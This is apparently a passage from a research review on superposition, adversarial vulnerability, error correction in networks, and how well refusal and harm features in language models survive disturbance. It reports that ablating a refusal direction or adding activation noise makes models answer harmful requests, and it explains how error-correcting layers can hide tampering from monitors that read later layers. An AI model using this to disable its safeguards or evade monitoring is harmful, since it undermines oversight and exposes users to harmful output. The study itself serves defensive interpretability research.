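Suppose three classes are stored in a plane, where A points right, B points up, and C points diagonally down and to the right. The input has evidence 1 for B and 0 for the others. The best attack towards A lowers the evidence for B, raises the evidence for A and, most of all, raises the evidence for C, because C overlaps positively with A and negatively with B. An attack of length 0.5 changes the evidence to 0.25 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.35 for C. B is still clearly correct, but the scores for A and B are now equal, and any further push makes the network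 answer A. If each class had its own dimension, the attack would need a length of 0.71 to make the scores equal, and the evidence for A and B would then be equal too.

If C pointed diagonally up and to the right, its evidence would not affect the choice between A and B. Stevinson and colleagues use this contrast to show that the number of dimensions alone does not determine an attack. The formula covers only two classes at a time, so an attack may also have to overcome a third class that scores higher than both.

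They compared the formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly takes a small step that increases the error, and shrinks the total change whenever it exceeds the permitted size. A cosine of 1 between the two attacks means that they point in the same direction.

| Classes | Dimensions | Cosine between the attack found and the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 |
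| 30 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 |

Random directions had an average cosine of zero with the formula. Adding a ReLU to the scores did not change the results for 30 or 90 classes. With 90 classes, a gradient-free attack reached a cosine of only 0.55.

These high values are partly expected, because in a linear network the gradient of the score difference is exactly g, so a search that follows the gradient should find the formula's direction. In an independent replication of the toy experiments, gradient attacks matched the formula just as well when every class had its own dimension, even though those attacks failed to fool the network. The replication also used a stricter baseline of random directions that did fool the network. Their cosine with the gradient attack was 0.64 for 6 classes, 0.43 for 30 and 0.21 for 90. The agreement between the attacks and the formula is therefore most informative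 for the largest network.

### Removing the bottleneck

Varying the number of classes per dimension tests more directly whether interference causes the vulnerability. When each class had its own dimension, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. With more classes per dimension, accuracy under attack fell steeply, both in their experiments and in the replication.

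| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The original accuracy in the first row is below 100% even though no attack succeeded, possibly because it also counts inputs that the network got wrong before the attack.

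The replicators trained their networks for four times as many steps, which they believe made the two-dimensional ones more robust. They also used a stronger search, with random starting points and several restarts. The original paper describes such restarts, but its released code lacks them. In the original results, five dimensions gave more protection than two whenever several classes shared a dimension. The replicators did not find this consistently, but they confirmed the main trend.

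So in a network this simple, interference is enough to create adversarial examples, and removing it eliminates nearly all of them.

### Why an attack on one network works on another

Attackers often prepare an attack on a network they can inspect and then use it on one they cannot. Interference would explain why this can work. Rotating all of a network's feature and readout directions together leaves their inner products unchanged. The list g depends only on those inner products, so the best attack also stays the same. Two networks whose features have the same arrangement, up to a rotation, are therefore vulnerable to the same input changes.

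Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which classes had evidence at the same time. They trained networks with seven classes in two dimensions from different random starting points and tried each network's attacks on the others. When the evidence for different classes was independent, the networks learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs that were active together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% of attacks transferred.

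The replication found the same order, but the sizes differed. It also showed that features that are often active together can collapse onto a shared direction when space is short, instead of moving to right angles. This would be dangerous for a safety-critical feature that usually appears alongside a harmless one, because a readout might be unable to distinguish them.

Language models train on similar text, so their features might also be arranged similarly, but one of Stevinson and colleagues' image experiments suggests they need not be. When they started from an extensively pretrained classifier, which reached almost 100% accuracy on ten classes, the class directions were evenly spaced but in a different order each time. They suggest that networks share an arrangement when the same classes are hard for them to distinguish.

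### Image classifiers

In an image classifier, many nonlinear layers lie between the pixels and the class directions. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacks changed the brightness of each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range.

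For each successful attack from class s to class t, they calculated two values for every class c. The first is the attack's effect on the score for c, estimated from the gradient at the pixels. The second is v_c·(v_t − v_s), the effect expected from the class directions alone. They then measured the correlation between the two values across classes, leaving out s and t because the attack has to change their scores. For example, when an attack made the network mistake a truck for a car, it also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps.

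| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation with the prediction | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with blur, noise, weather and so on | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The correlation followed the same trend on three other sets of images and in two other network designs. On the set with 100 classes, for example, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34. The trend also appeared without a narrow layer. When a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the activations effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

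A narrow layer would produce part of this correlation whatever the attack did. Both lists use the same class directions, so the correlation mainly measures how closely the attack moves the activations along v_t − v_s. In two dimensions, any attack that raises t relative to s must move the activations within 90 degrees of that direction. If every direction in that range were equally likely, the average cosine would be 0.64. With evenly spread classes, we should therefore compare the 0.89 with a baseline of roughly 0.6.

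The last column of the table is more useful for judging how much of the vulnerability comes from interference. Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions reduced the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. Of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, it still got about 20% right with two dimensions and about 15% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability does not simply reflect a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose together with clean accuracy. But the same figures show that interference between the final class directions was not the main cause either, since the network remained just as easy to fool without most of it, whereas the same change had eliminated the attacks in the toy classifier.

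Interference in earlier layers could still be responsible, because the experiment changed only the last stage. The attacks may also have been too strong to show a difference, since they fooled nearly every network.

No one has independently confirmed the image correlations yet. Second Look Research's *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability* provides 80 vision transformers trained to replicate this part of the work. Their clean accuracies on CIFAR-10, from 54.0% to 89.9%, are close to the original ones, but the release does not include correlations between attacks and class directions. Twenty of the networks had adversarial training. In the narrowest, it raised clean accuracy from 54.0% to 78.4%, although Elhage and colleagues' reasoning implies a loss. Second Look Research suggests that adversarial training may have acted as a regulariser there, and says the result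 needs further testing.

### Indirect evidence from sparse autoencoders

To study features in earlier layers, Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had been adversarially trained against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. They infer that these versions had less superposition, because more features and more overlap should make activations harder to reconstruct.

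They could not think of another explanation, but one possibility is that adversarial training makes the activations vary along fewer dimensions. An SAE could then reconstruct the activations more easily, whether or not the features overlap less.

They also counted active features under attack. In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated 126 SAE features on average. The average was 128 after a single gradient step and 351 after a full gradient search. We would expect this if attacks work by slightly activating many interfering features. However, the SAEs were trained on ordinary activations, and attacked images produce unusual ones, which might activate more features for other reasons.

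Stevinson and colleagues ran a small test on CLIP, a large vision model, which shows that SAEs do not provide a simple defence. They used only images that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, so accuracy under attack was zero. Replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised accuracy to between 1% and 2% at three of the four layers tested and to 11% at the last. Adding random noise to the same images left accuracy at 98%.

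### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it often does not. They too trained an SAE on each layer, but they measured how evenly the network used the SAE's features. Let pᵢ be feature i's share of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is

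F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If four features have equal shares of the activation, F is 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy networks with 20 features and 5 neurons, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights.

They trained networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, with attacks of increasing strength. The effect depended on how difficult the task was for the network.

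| Network and task | Effect of adversarial training on F |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Increase, up to twice the original number |
| Three classes | Increase with weak attacks, then decrease with strong ones |
| Ten classes | Decrease of up to 60%, especially in early layers |
| Single-layer networks with 8 neurons | Decrease for any number of classes |
| Single-layer networks with 512 neurons | Increase, even with ten classes |

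In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the late layers. In a version a quarter as wide, the growth in the late layers disappeared. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features as a defense, while those without it drop features. Some results didn't fit this pattern. For example, some networks had fewer features with two classes than with three.

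This seems to conflict with Gorton and Lewis, who found signs of less superposition in robust versions of the same kind of network. But their networks had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much harder task than CIFAR-10, and Bereska and colleagues say that a harder task should lead to fewer features. The two groups also used different measures, the error of an SAE and the evenness of its features, which need not change together.

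Neither measure shows how much the features overlap. A network with spare dimensions can add features at right angles to the others, and storing several copies of a feature can make reading it more robust. So F can increase without giving an attacker more interference to exploit. F also gives very little weight to rarely active features, which may include safety-critical ones. Bereska and colleagues say that their results do not establish how superposition and robustness are causally connected, and their paper does not tabulate the networks' accuracy under attack. Their findings do show that a more robust network does not always have fewer features.

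### Explanations that do not need interference

The main rival explanation concerns what a network learns rather than how it stores it. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on non-robust features, which Elimadi describes as patterns that help to predict the correct answer on clean data but stop doing so when the input changes slightly. For instance, a faint texture might reliably distinguish cats from dogs in a set of photographs. An attacker can then replace the texture without visibly changing the animal.

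Ilyas and colleagues supported this with an experiment. They altered images so that a network mistook them for another class, labeled the images with that wrong class, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified unaltered images correctly, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes rather than quirks of the first network. Gorton and Lewis reply that interference could also explain this result, because an attack that works through interference is still made up of useful features.

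The two explanations differ on what would happen if every feature had its own dimension. According to Stevinson and colleagues, a feature can be robust if it is at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile if it overlaps with them. In the other explanation, the pattern itself is fragile, so its direction makes no difference. The vision transformers with ten dimensions for ten classes remained vulnerable to attack, which is consistent with fragile patterns but also with interference in earlier layers.

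Adversarial examples can also arise from the properties of high-dimensional spaces, since an adversary does more damage than random noise even to a single feature. Other researchers point to the shape of the boundaries between classes. Stevinson and colleagues see these explanations as complementary to theirs, and describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

Nobody has yet measured how much of an ordinary deep network's vulnerability comes from interference. That would require reducing the overlap between features throughout the network without changing the features, and Gorton and Lewis note that no method for this exists.

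How to protect a feature such as "this request is harmful" depends on the answer. If attackers corrupt it through unrelated features, moving its direction away from the directions of those features should help. If the model instead recognises harmful requests partly by fragile cues, such as particular words, an attacker can remove those cues by rewording the request, and the feature would then fail to activate even if it had a dimension to itself.

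## Do networks correct errors while they compute?

In a deep network, interference passes through many layers before it reaches an answer or a monitor. It can grow or shrink, depending on whether the layers correct it.

### Why errors would build up

Suppose our layer of 4,096 dimensions stores a million features and 25 of them are active. Cross-talk then typically shifts each reading by √(25/4096), or about 0.08, which is harmless with a threshold of 0.5. Now suppose the next layer reads every feature linearly and writes the readings along a new, unrelated set of directions. Besides the 25 real features, it writes about a million false ones at a strength of around 0.08. The squares of these strengths add up to about 6,100, so the false features disturb the next readings as much as 6,100 fully active features would. This shifts a typical reading by 1.2, which is more than the signal. Each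 further layer of this kind multiplies the error by √(n/m), here 15.6, the same factor by which overlap amplifies an attack on the input.

*Some costs of superposition* warns of this compounding but leaves open how a network would prevent it and how much computation that would take. *Circuits in superposition 2* finds errors compounding in the same way in a network built to run many small circuits on shared neurons. Signals from the active circuits leak into inactive ones and return as noise one layer later. The largest errors therefore first appear in the second layer, and an experiment on a single layer would miss them.

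Applying a separate threshold to each feature would remove small errors before they spread, but it would take at least one neuron per feature. A layer that represents a million features with 4,096 neurons has too few for this, so its features must share neurons for error correction too.

### A layer that corrects errors

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs such a layer for features that are either on or off. The construction assumes that at most k features are on and that every linear reading is within ε of the true value. Each feature gets a random set of neurons, each with a random sign. A neuron belongs to a given feature's set with probability 1/√(mk). With m = 4096 and k = 4 this is 1/128, so each feature has about 32 neurons.

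1. The layer reads each feature along its old direction.
2. It adds the reading, with the right sign, to each of the feature's 32 neurons. Both steps are linear, so a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix performs them together, without a million intermediate neurons.
3. It rounds each neuron's sum to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. A single stair is 3·(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)), which is 0 up to 1/3 and 1 from 2/3 onwards. Four stairs take eight ReLUs.
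4. It rescales the result. A later layer can now read a feature by averaging its 32 neurons, with their signs.

Without errors, every sum in step 3 would be a whole number. Errors in the readings shift the sums, but as long as no shift exceeds 1/3, rounding removes them completely. The error of the new readings is then at most of order

log m · √(k/m),

which no longer depends on ε. It is roughly the cross-talk of a fresh random code, so the layer resets the interference instead of eliminating it.

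The layer can fail in two ways. The first is too much interference in the input. Each neuron receives readings from about n/√(mk) features, and their errors have random signs, so together they shift the sum by about ε times the square root of that number. Hänni and colleagues prove their bound for

ε < K · m^(1/4) / (n^(1/2) k^(1/4)),

where K is a logarithmic factor. If only a few features are active, this allows n to grow almost as fast as m^1.5.

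The other failure is a collision. If three active features share a neuron with the same sign, the correct sum is 3, but the staircase stops at 2. Hänni and colleagues keep such cases rare by assuming that k is smaller than the cube root of m, which is 16 in our layer. With four active features, three of them would share a neuron in fewer than one input in a hundred.

These results apply to very wide layers, and ours is too narrow. For m = 4096, m^1.5 is 262,144 features. Each neuron would receive 2,048 readings, each off by about 1/32, and their sum would typically be off by about 1.4, far more than the 1/3 that rounding can correct. The typical error falls to 1/3 at about 14,600 features, and even then about a third of the neurons would round wrongly. Averaging over 32 neurons would make up for some of these mistakes, and a version tuned for small layers might do better. But the theorem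 does not show that a layer of realistic width can correct errors for a million features.

Error correction lets sufficiently wide networks carry out deep computations. Hänni and colleagues alternate correction layers with layers that compute the logical AND of pairs of features. A network of width n^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors, can then run a logical circuit with n gates per step for any number of steps polynomial in n. Its output is correct on all but a negligible share of the inputs that keep at most k features active.

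### Why computing costs more than storing

The width needed to store n features grows only with the logarithm of n. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing with features requires much more width. In their simplest task, the network has to rearrange its features into an order determined by its weights. A million features have 1,000,000! possible orders, and each order needs its own setting of the weights. The weights must therefore contain at least log₂(1,000,000!) bits, or about 18.5 million.

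The activations only have to record which features are active, which takes about 415 bits for 25 active features out of a million. Sparsity keeps that number small, but it does not reduce what the weights must store, because they need an instruction for every feature, including the inactive ones.

The same counting argument applies to ANDs of pairs. Computing n output features takes at least on the order of n log n bits of parameters. If the weights form square matrices with a fixed number of bits per entry, the network needs at least on the order of √(n log n) neurons. Conversely, m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. For example, one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16 bits per entry holds 268 million bits, enough to specify one ordering of about 12 million features. A layer of 4,096 neurons has room for at least 390 million directions with overlaps of at most 0.1.

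The limit still holds when the network is allowed some errors, and the proof uses coding theory. Adler and Shavit treat each function the network might have to compute as a codeword, with one symbol for every possible input. They select functions that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. A network that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs is then closer to the right function than to any other selected function, so its weights still identify the right one.

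Their own construction uses on the order of √n · log n neurons, which is close to the limit. It too reads the features out, computes and writes them back in compressed form, then uses thresholds to turn values near 0 and 1 into exact zeros and ones. No error remains, so any number of layers can be stacked. The neuron codes that Adler and colleagues later found in small trained networks resemble one part of this design. However, allowing k active features multiplies the required network size by about k · 2ᵏ · log n, and k · 2ᵏ alone exceeds 10,000 for ten active features. The lower bound is also weaker if the outputs may appear in any order. Small trained networks may be much less efficient than these limits allow. The one in *Compressed Computation* (2025), which learns to compute ANDs, uses far more parameters than the theory requires.

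### Older answers to the same problem

In the 1950s, John von Neumann asked how a machine could compute reliably with parts that sometimes fail. He proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of wires and following each computing step with a restoring step, in which gates take majority votes over randomly chosen wires from the bundle. If a share q of the wires is wrong, a vote over three of them is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is less than q when q is below one half. If the gates also flip their outputs 1% of the time, the share of wrong wires in a large bundle settles at about 1.03%, however many steps follow. Without voting, a signal on a single wire is wrong 43% of the time after 100 such gates. Voting over three wires stops working once gates fail more than one time in six.

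Hänni and colleagues' layer also spreads each signal over a bundle of neurons and then restores it. But its bundles share neurons, and the errors come from other features rather than independent faults, so someone who can choose which features are active can influence the errors.

Associative memories are another model of error correction, in which the stored patterns are the codewords. Modern versions return an average of the patterns, weighted by their overlap with the query. The usual weighting, softmax, leaves some weight on every pattern, so retrieval is approximate. Santos and colleagues use weightings that put all the weight on one pattern when its overlap exceeds the others' by a fixed margin, which makes retrieval exact in a single step.

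If all patterns have length M and are at least 60 degrees apart, the minimum distance is M and the correction radius is M/2. The number of patterns that fit grows at least as fast as (2/√3)ᵐ. Santos and colleagues prove that retrieval is exact for any disturbance up to nearly M/4, provided the overlaps are scaled up enough before the weighting. Their guarantee covers only about half the correction radius because the proof allows for two patterns being as far as 2M apart. Using the patterns' actual distances raises the guarantee to nearly M/2, so this decoder is close to the best possible.

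The capacity is exponential only in the width of the activations. The memory compares the query with every pattern, so it needs a separate row of numbers for each one. The attention layers of language models perform essentially the same update, but their patterns come from the tokens in the current text. This kind of memory also retrieves one pattern at a time, while activations combine several features. Santos and colleagues extend exact retrieval to sets of patterns, again provided the right set scores far enough above the others.

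### Plateaus in language models

To test whether language models correct errors, researchers change the activations in an early layer and measure how much later layers change. They do this in the residual stream, the set of activations to which each layer adds its output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions where small changes hardly affect the output, though the output is highly sensitive to changes at the boundaries. The regions appeared during training and became sharper with more training and in larger models. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, describe the same pattern. When they gradually changed one input's activations into another's, the later activations changed little for most of the way and then shifted suddenly.

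Error correction would produce plateaus like these, but so would ignoring all small changes. A network that computes in superposition has to suppress cross-talk, which is spread over many features, while still responding to a change along a single feature's direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim test for this selectivity in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

They took activations from layer 2 of the language model Gemma-2-9B for 30 short pieces of web text and rotated them towards a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed. For each angle, they measured how far the activations in the second-to-last layer moved and took the median over the 30 texts as the response. They defined the end of the plateau as the angle where the response reaches a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set this threshold at half the maximum response along the less responsive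 direction.

Then they mixed the two directions in different proportions. Let x be the part of the push along the first direction, divided by the push that ends the plateau along that direction alone, and define y in the same way for the second. The points where the plateau ends should lie on a curve called a superellipse:

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, the curve is a circle, and an even mixture ends the plateau at the same total size as either direction alone. If p is very large, the curve is nearly a square, so each direction has its own threshold and an even mixture has to be √2 times as large to end the plateau. A p above 2 means the model responds more strongly to the pure directions than to mixtures of them.

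With p = 2, a network cannot single out more directions than it has dimensions. The response then depends on a weighted sum of squared components, which an m × m matrix describes. This matrix has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, so it cannot have a separate peak for each of n features when n is greater than m. In the triangle, the squared components along the three directions add up to 3/2 of the squared length of the push, whichever way it points. Even m perpendicular features do not all stand out. If the weights are equal, all directions are equally sensitive, and if they are not, a mixture of two sensitive features has more effect than the least sensitive feature.

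The candidate features came from three sources. The first was 33 contrastive directions, which are differences between mean activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They covered natural languages, programming languages and 14 other concepts, including refusal and honesty. The second was the 33 most active directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The third was MELBO, which searches for directions with the largest effect on later layers. The controls were random directions, the main directions in which ordinary activations vary (PCA), and averages of differences between randomly paired activations. The last control is the strictest, because it differs from the contrastive directions only in that the paired texts have no concept in common.

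| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Extra push needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | Under 1% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | Under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | Under 1% |

The last column follows from the formula, which gives a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). The difference between features and controls is consistent but small compared with the 41% increase that fully independent thresholds would require.

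The result for contrastive directions also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It held with other layers, thresholds, response measures and kinds of text, with mean p between 2.24 and 2.63. As the researchers gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked the method on toy networks that remove noise from inputs with two active features. Each network had 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. Along the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4. In one network, the plateau ended at a push of 4.1 to 4.3 along two single features, 4.70 along their even mixture and 5.93 along random directions. Test directions that overlapped the true ones by only about 0.8 gave a p between 2.3 and 2.6, similar to the language models. They therefore think their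 language-model measurements are probably a lower limit on p for the models' true features.

A somewhat higher p would make sense, because p = 2.4 is hardly enough to distinguish one feature from a very large number of others. If a million equally important features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a push along one of them overlaps with each of the others by only about 1/64. But at p = 2.42, the contributions from these overlaps add up to about 50 times the feature's own, so the response would be almost the same in every direction. The feature's own contribution exceeds their total only when p reaches about 3.5. So either the true p is higher than the measured one, or the later layers respond to far fewer than a million features.

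### Other explanations for the plateaus

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus may reflect a general robustness learned in training, which a model could have with or without error correction. But general robustness would not explain why p is higher for candidate features than for the controls. They also consider that ordinary activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that later layers may push activations that stray slightly from this surface back onto it. This would correct errors without treating features as fixed directions.

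An earlier experiment fits this second explanation better. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by adding SAE directions and found that they did not have plateaus like those around real activations. If the model corrected each feature separately, a sum of real features should have a plateau too. But the artificial activations may have lacked one because SAE directions are imperfect estimates of the features.

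Measurements of sensitive directions have also misled researchers before. *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reported that GPT-2 reacted more to a push towards another real activation than to a random push. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result, because the choice of baseline might largely explain the difference. The stricter controls in the 2026 study reduce this concern, but a high p does not prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

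### What correction does to a deliberate push

Any layer that corrects errors has to let real features through. It receives only the activations, so it cannot distinguish a feature that an attacker added from one that the earlier layers computed.

The staircase of Hänni and colleagues shows what follows from this, if we ignore other interference. Suppose "this request is harmful" is active at strength 1 and an attacker lowers it by 0.3. The layer rounds 0.7 up to 1 and the attack fails. If the attacker lowers it by 0.6, the layer turns the remaining 0.4 into 0.2, and a second correction layer completes the attack by turning that into 0. Similarly, a false feature at strength 0.6 grows to 0.8 and then to 1. With enough correction layers, any push below 0.5 disappears, but a larger one becomes a full error. Repeated correction can therefore reach the limit of half the distance but cannot exceed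 it.

The same layers can withstand much larger disturbances that are spread out. A random push of length 0.6 shifts each reading by only about 0.01, and a push of that length divided equally among four perpendicular features shifts each of their readings by 0.3, which the layer removes. Correction can also stop a cross-talk attack if it acts early enough. In the earlier example, eight unrelated features lowered the harmfulness reading from 1 to 0.44. Four of them would lower it to about 0.72, and the staircase would restore it to 1, but with all eight the staircase would lower the reading further.

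This also affects where to place a monitor. Before the correction, a reading of 0.4 is suspicious because the feature is neither clearly on nor clearly off. Afterwards, the feature looks as if it was never active, so a monitor that reads only later layers cannot detect that anything was wrong.

A monitor may also read a feature that the network does not correct. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights allows linear readouts of the ANDs of all pairs of its input features, although nothing in the network uses them. A probe can therefore find a concept that is only a by-product of other computations. The network would not need to protect such a feature from interference, even if it reliably corrected the features it uses.

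## How well do safety features in language models survive disturbance?

If a network corrects errors only in the features it uses, whether a safety feature survives disturbance depends on how the model stores and uses it. Refusal is the best-studied case. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computes one refusal direction for each of several chat models from their mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations largely disabled refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions.

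*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) repeats the test on newer models. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 normally refused 71.3% of harmful requests and 0.8% of harmless ones. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests to 0.2%, and adding it raised the rate for harmless requests to 99.8%. A reply counted as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a refusal phrase, so these rates don't measure whether the other replies were harmful.

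### One direction or several

Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 for regions of such directions, and in every model it found cones with up to five perpendicular directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared the directions for eleven kinds of refusal. The cosine between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

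These results conflict less than they seem to. If every pair of the eleven directions had a cosine of 0.5, each direction would have a cosine of 0.74 with their average, so more than half of its squared length would lie along one common direction. The paper's SAE results also suggest that the different kinds of refusal share a core of features, with further features shaping the style of each kind. Pushing the activations along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

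Several directions could provide redundancy, as copies do in a repetition code, but only if the others still worked after one failed. The search for cones selected directions that each control refusal, which doesn't show that the others would take over. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found some sign of a backup, since components of refusal remained after ablation. The number of independent directions may also depend on the training data, since *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links more varied refusal wording to a refusal subspace of higher rank.

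### Recognising harm and refusing

Recent measurements support the earlier finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a cosine of at most 0.10 between the harm direction and the change that accompanies refusal in every layer of a multilingual model. The harm signal peaked in layer 9, while that change kept growing, from a length of 2.2 in layer 4 to 81.7 in layer 18.

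The harm signal was much stronger in GPT-OSS than in the multilingual model. The average readings for harmful and harmless requests were 5.01 standard deviations apart in GPT-OSS and at most 0.95 apart in the multilingual model. If the readings follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies about 0.6% of requests in GPT-OSS and about 32% in the multilingual model. A single linear reading of harm in the multilingual model is therefore unreliable even without added disturbance.

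A disturbance can cause a harmful answer by corrupting either a model's perception of harm or its tendency to comply, with different side effects. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a test in which a reasoning model had to classify a harmful request instead of carrying it out. Weakening the model's perception of harm made it call the request safe, while weakening its tendency to comply made it decline to classify the request. A corrupted harm feature needs a different remedy from a broken link between harm and refusal, but *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates alone cannot show which has failed.

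Safety features also share space with ordinary ones. About 85% of the harm direction in GPT-OSS lay outside the subspace of moral concepts, but the overlap was still several times what chance would produce. Across four models, refusal depended specifically on harm in two and on broader moral content in one, and the result for the fourth was unclear. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) similarly found no linear subspace that belonged to safety alone in fine-tuning experiments. None of this suggests that training reserves a protected region for safety features.

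### How far harmful requests are from harmless ones

Nobody seems to have measured the minimum distance of a safety feature in a language model. The closest available figure is the distance between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, measured this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose activations have 1,536 dimensions, using 256 requests of each kind. The distance was between 33 and 61 times the typical spread along a single dimension among requests of the same kind, depending on the layer.

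Requests within each group also differ in 1,536 entries, so two requests of the same kind are typically √(2 × 1536) ≈ 55 apart, which is not much less than the distance of 61. A harmful and a harmless request are typically about 83 apart, so a harmful request is only about one and a half times as far from a harmless request as from another harmful one.

The minimum distance depends on the closest pair, which could be much less than 83 apart. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a collection of blunt harmful instructions, and the harmless ones came from a general instruction set. The comparison therefore probably includes few borderline cases, such as requests from people who defend computer systems. To measure the minimum distance, researchers would need to list pairs of requests that the model must treat differently, then search for the closest pair. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) describe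 a safety boundary in activation space that harmful requests cross when attacks succeed, but a boundary alone doesn't give the distance between the nearest states on either side.

The distance also depends on the language. In the multilingual model, the harmful and harmless averages were 37.4 apart in English but 22 to 25 apart in the Indian languages tested. A push of length 15 toward the harmless average would take an average harmful request past the midpoint in any of those languages, but not in English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) also finds that other models separate harmful and harmless requests most clearly in English, although the refusal direction stayed the same across languages.

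### Random noise in the activations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, added random noise inside ten chat models, increasing it step by step. They measured how many of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests each model answered and used perplexity to measure how well it still predicted ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

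As noise increased, harmful answers rose faster and faster up to a peak. With more noise than that, the models produced meaningless text, which is useless to an attacker too. The table shows five of the ten models at the noise level where the number of harmful answers peaked.

| Model | Standard deviation of the noise | Harmful requests answered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.045 | 1.3% → 56.7% | 7.84 → 7.91 |
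| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.200 | 0.0% → 37.5% | 5.74 → 5.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.200 | 34.6% → 73.2% | 6.13 → 6.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.075 | 0.2% → 69.2% | 8.05 → 14.79 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.040 | 0.0% → 82.6% | 6.71 → 24.79 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models lose safety before they lose usefulness. The first three rows support this well, but perplexity nearly doubled in Llama-3.1-8B and more than tripled in Phi-3-Mini. It rose by less than 15% in five of the ten models.

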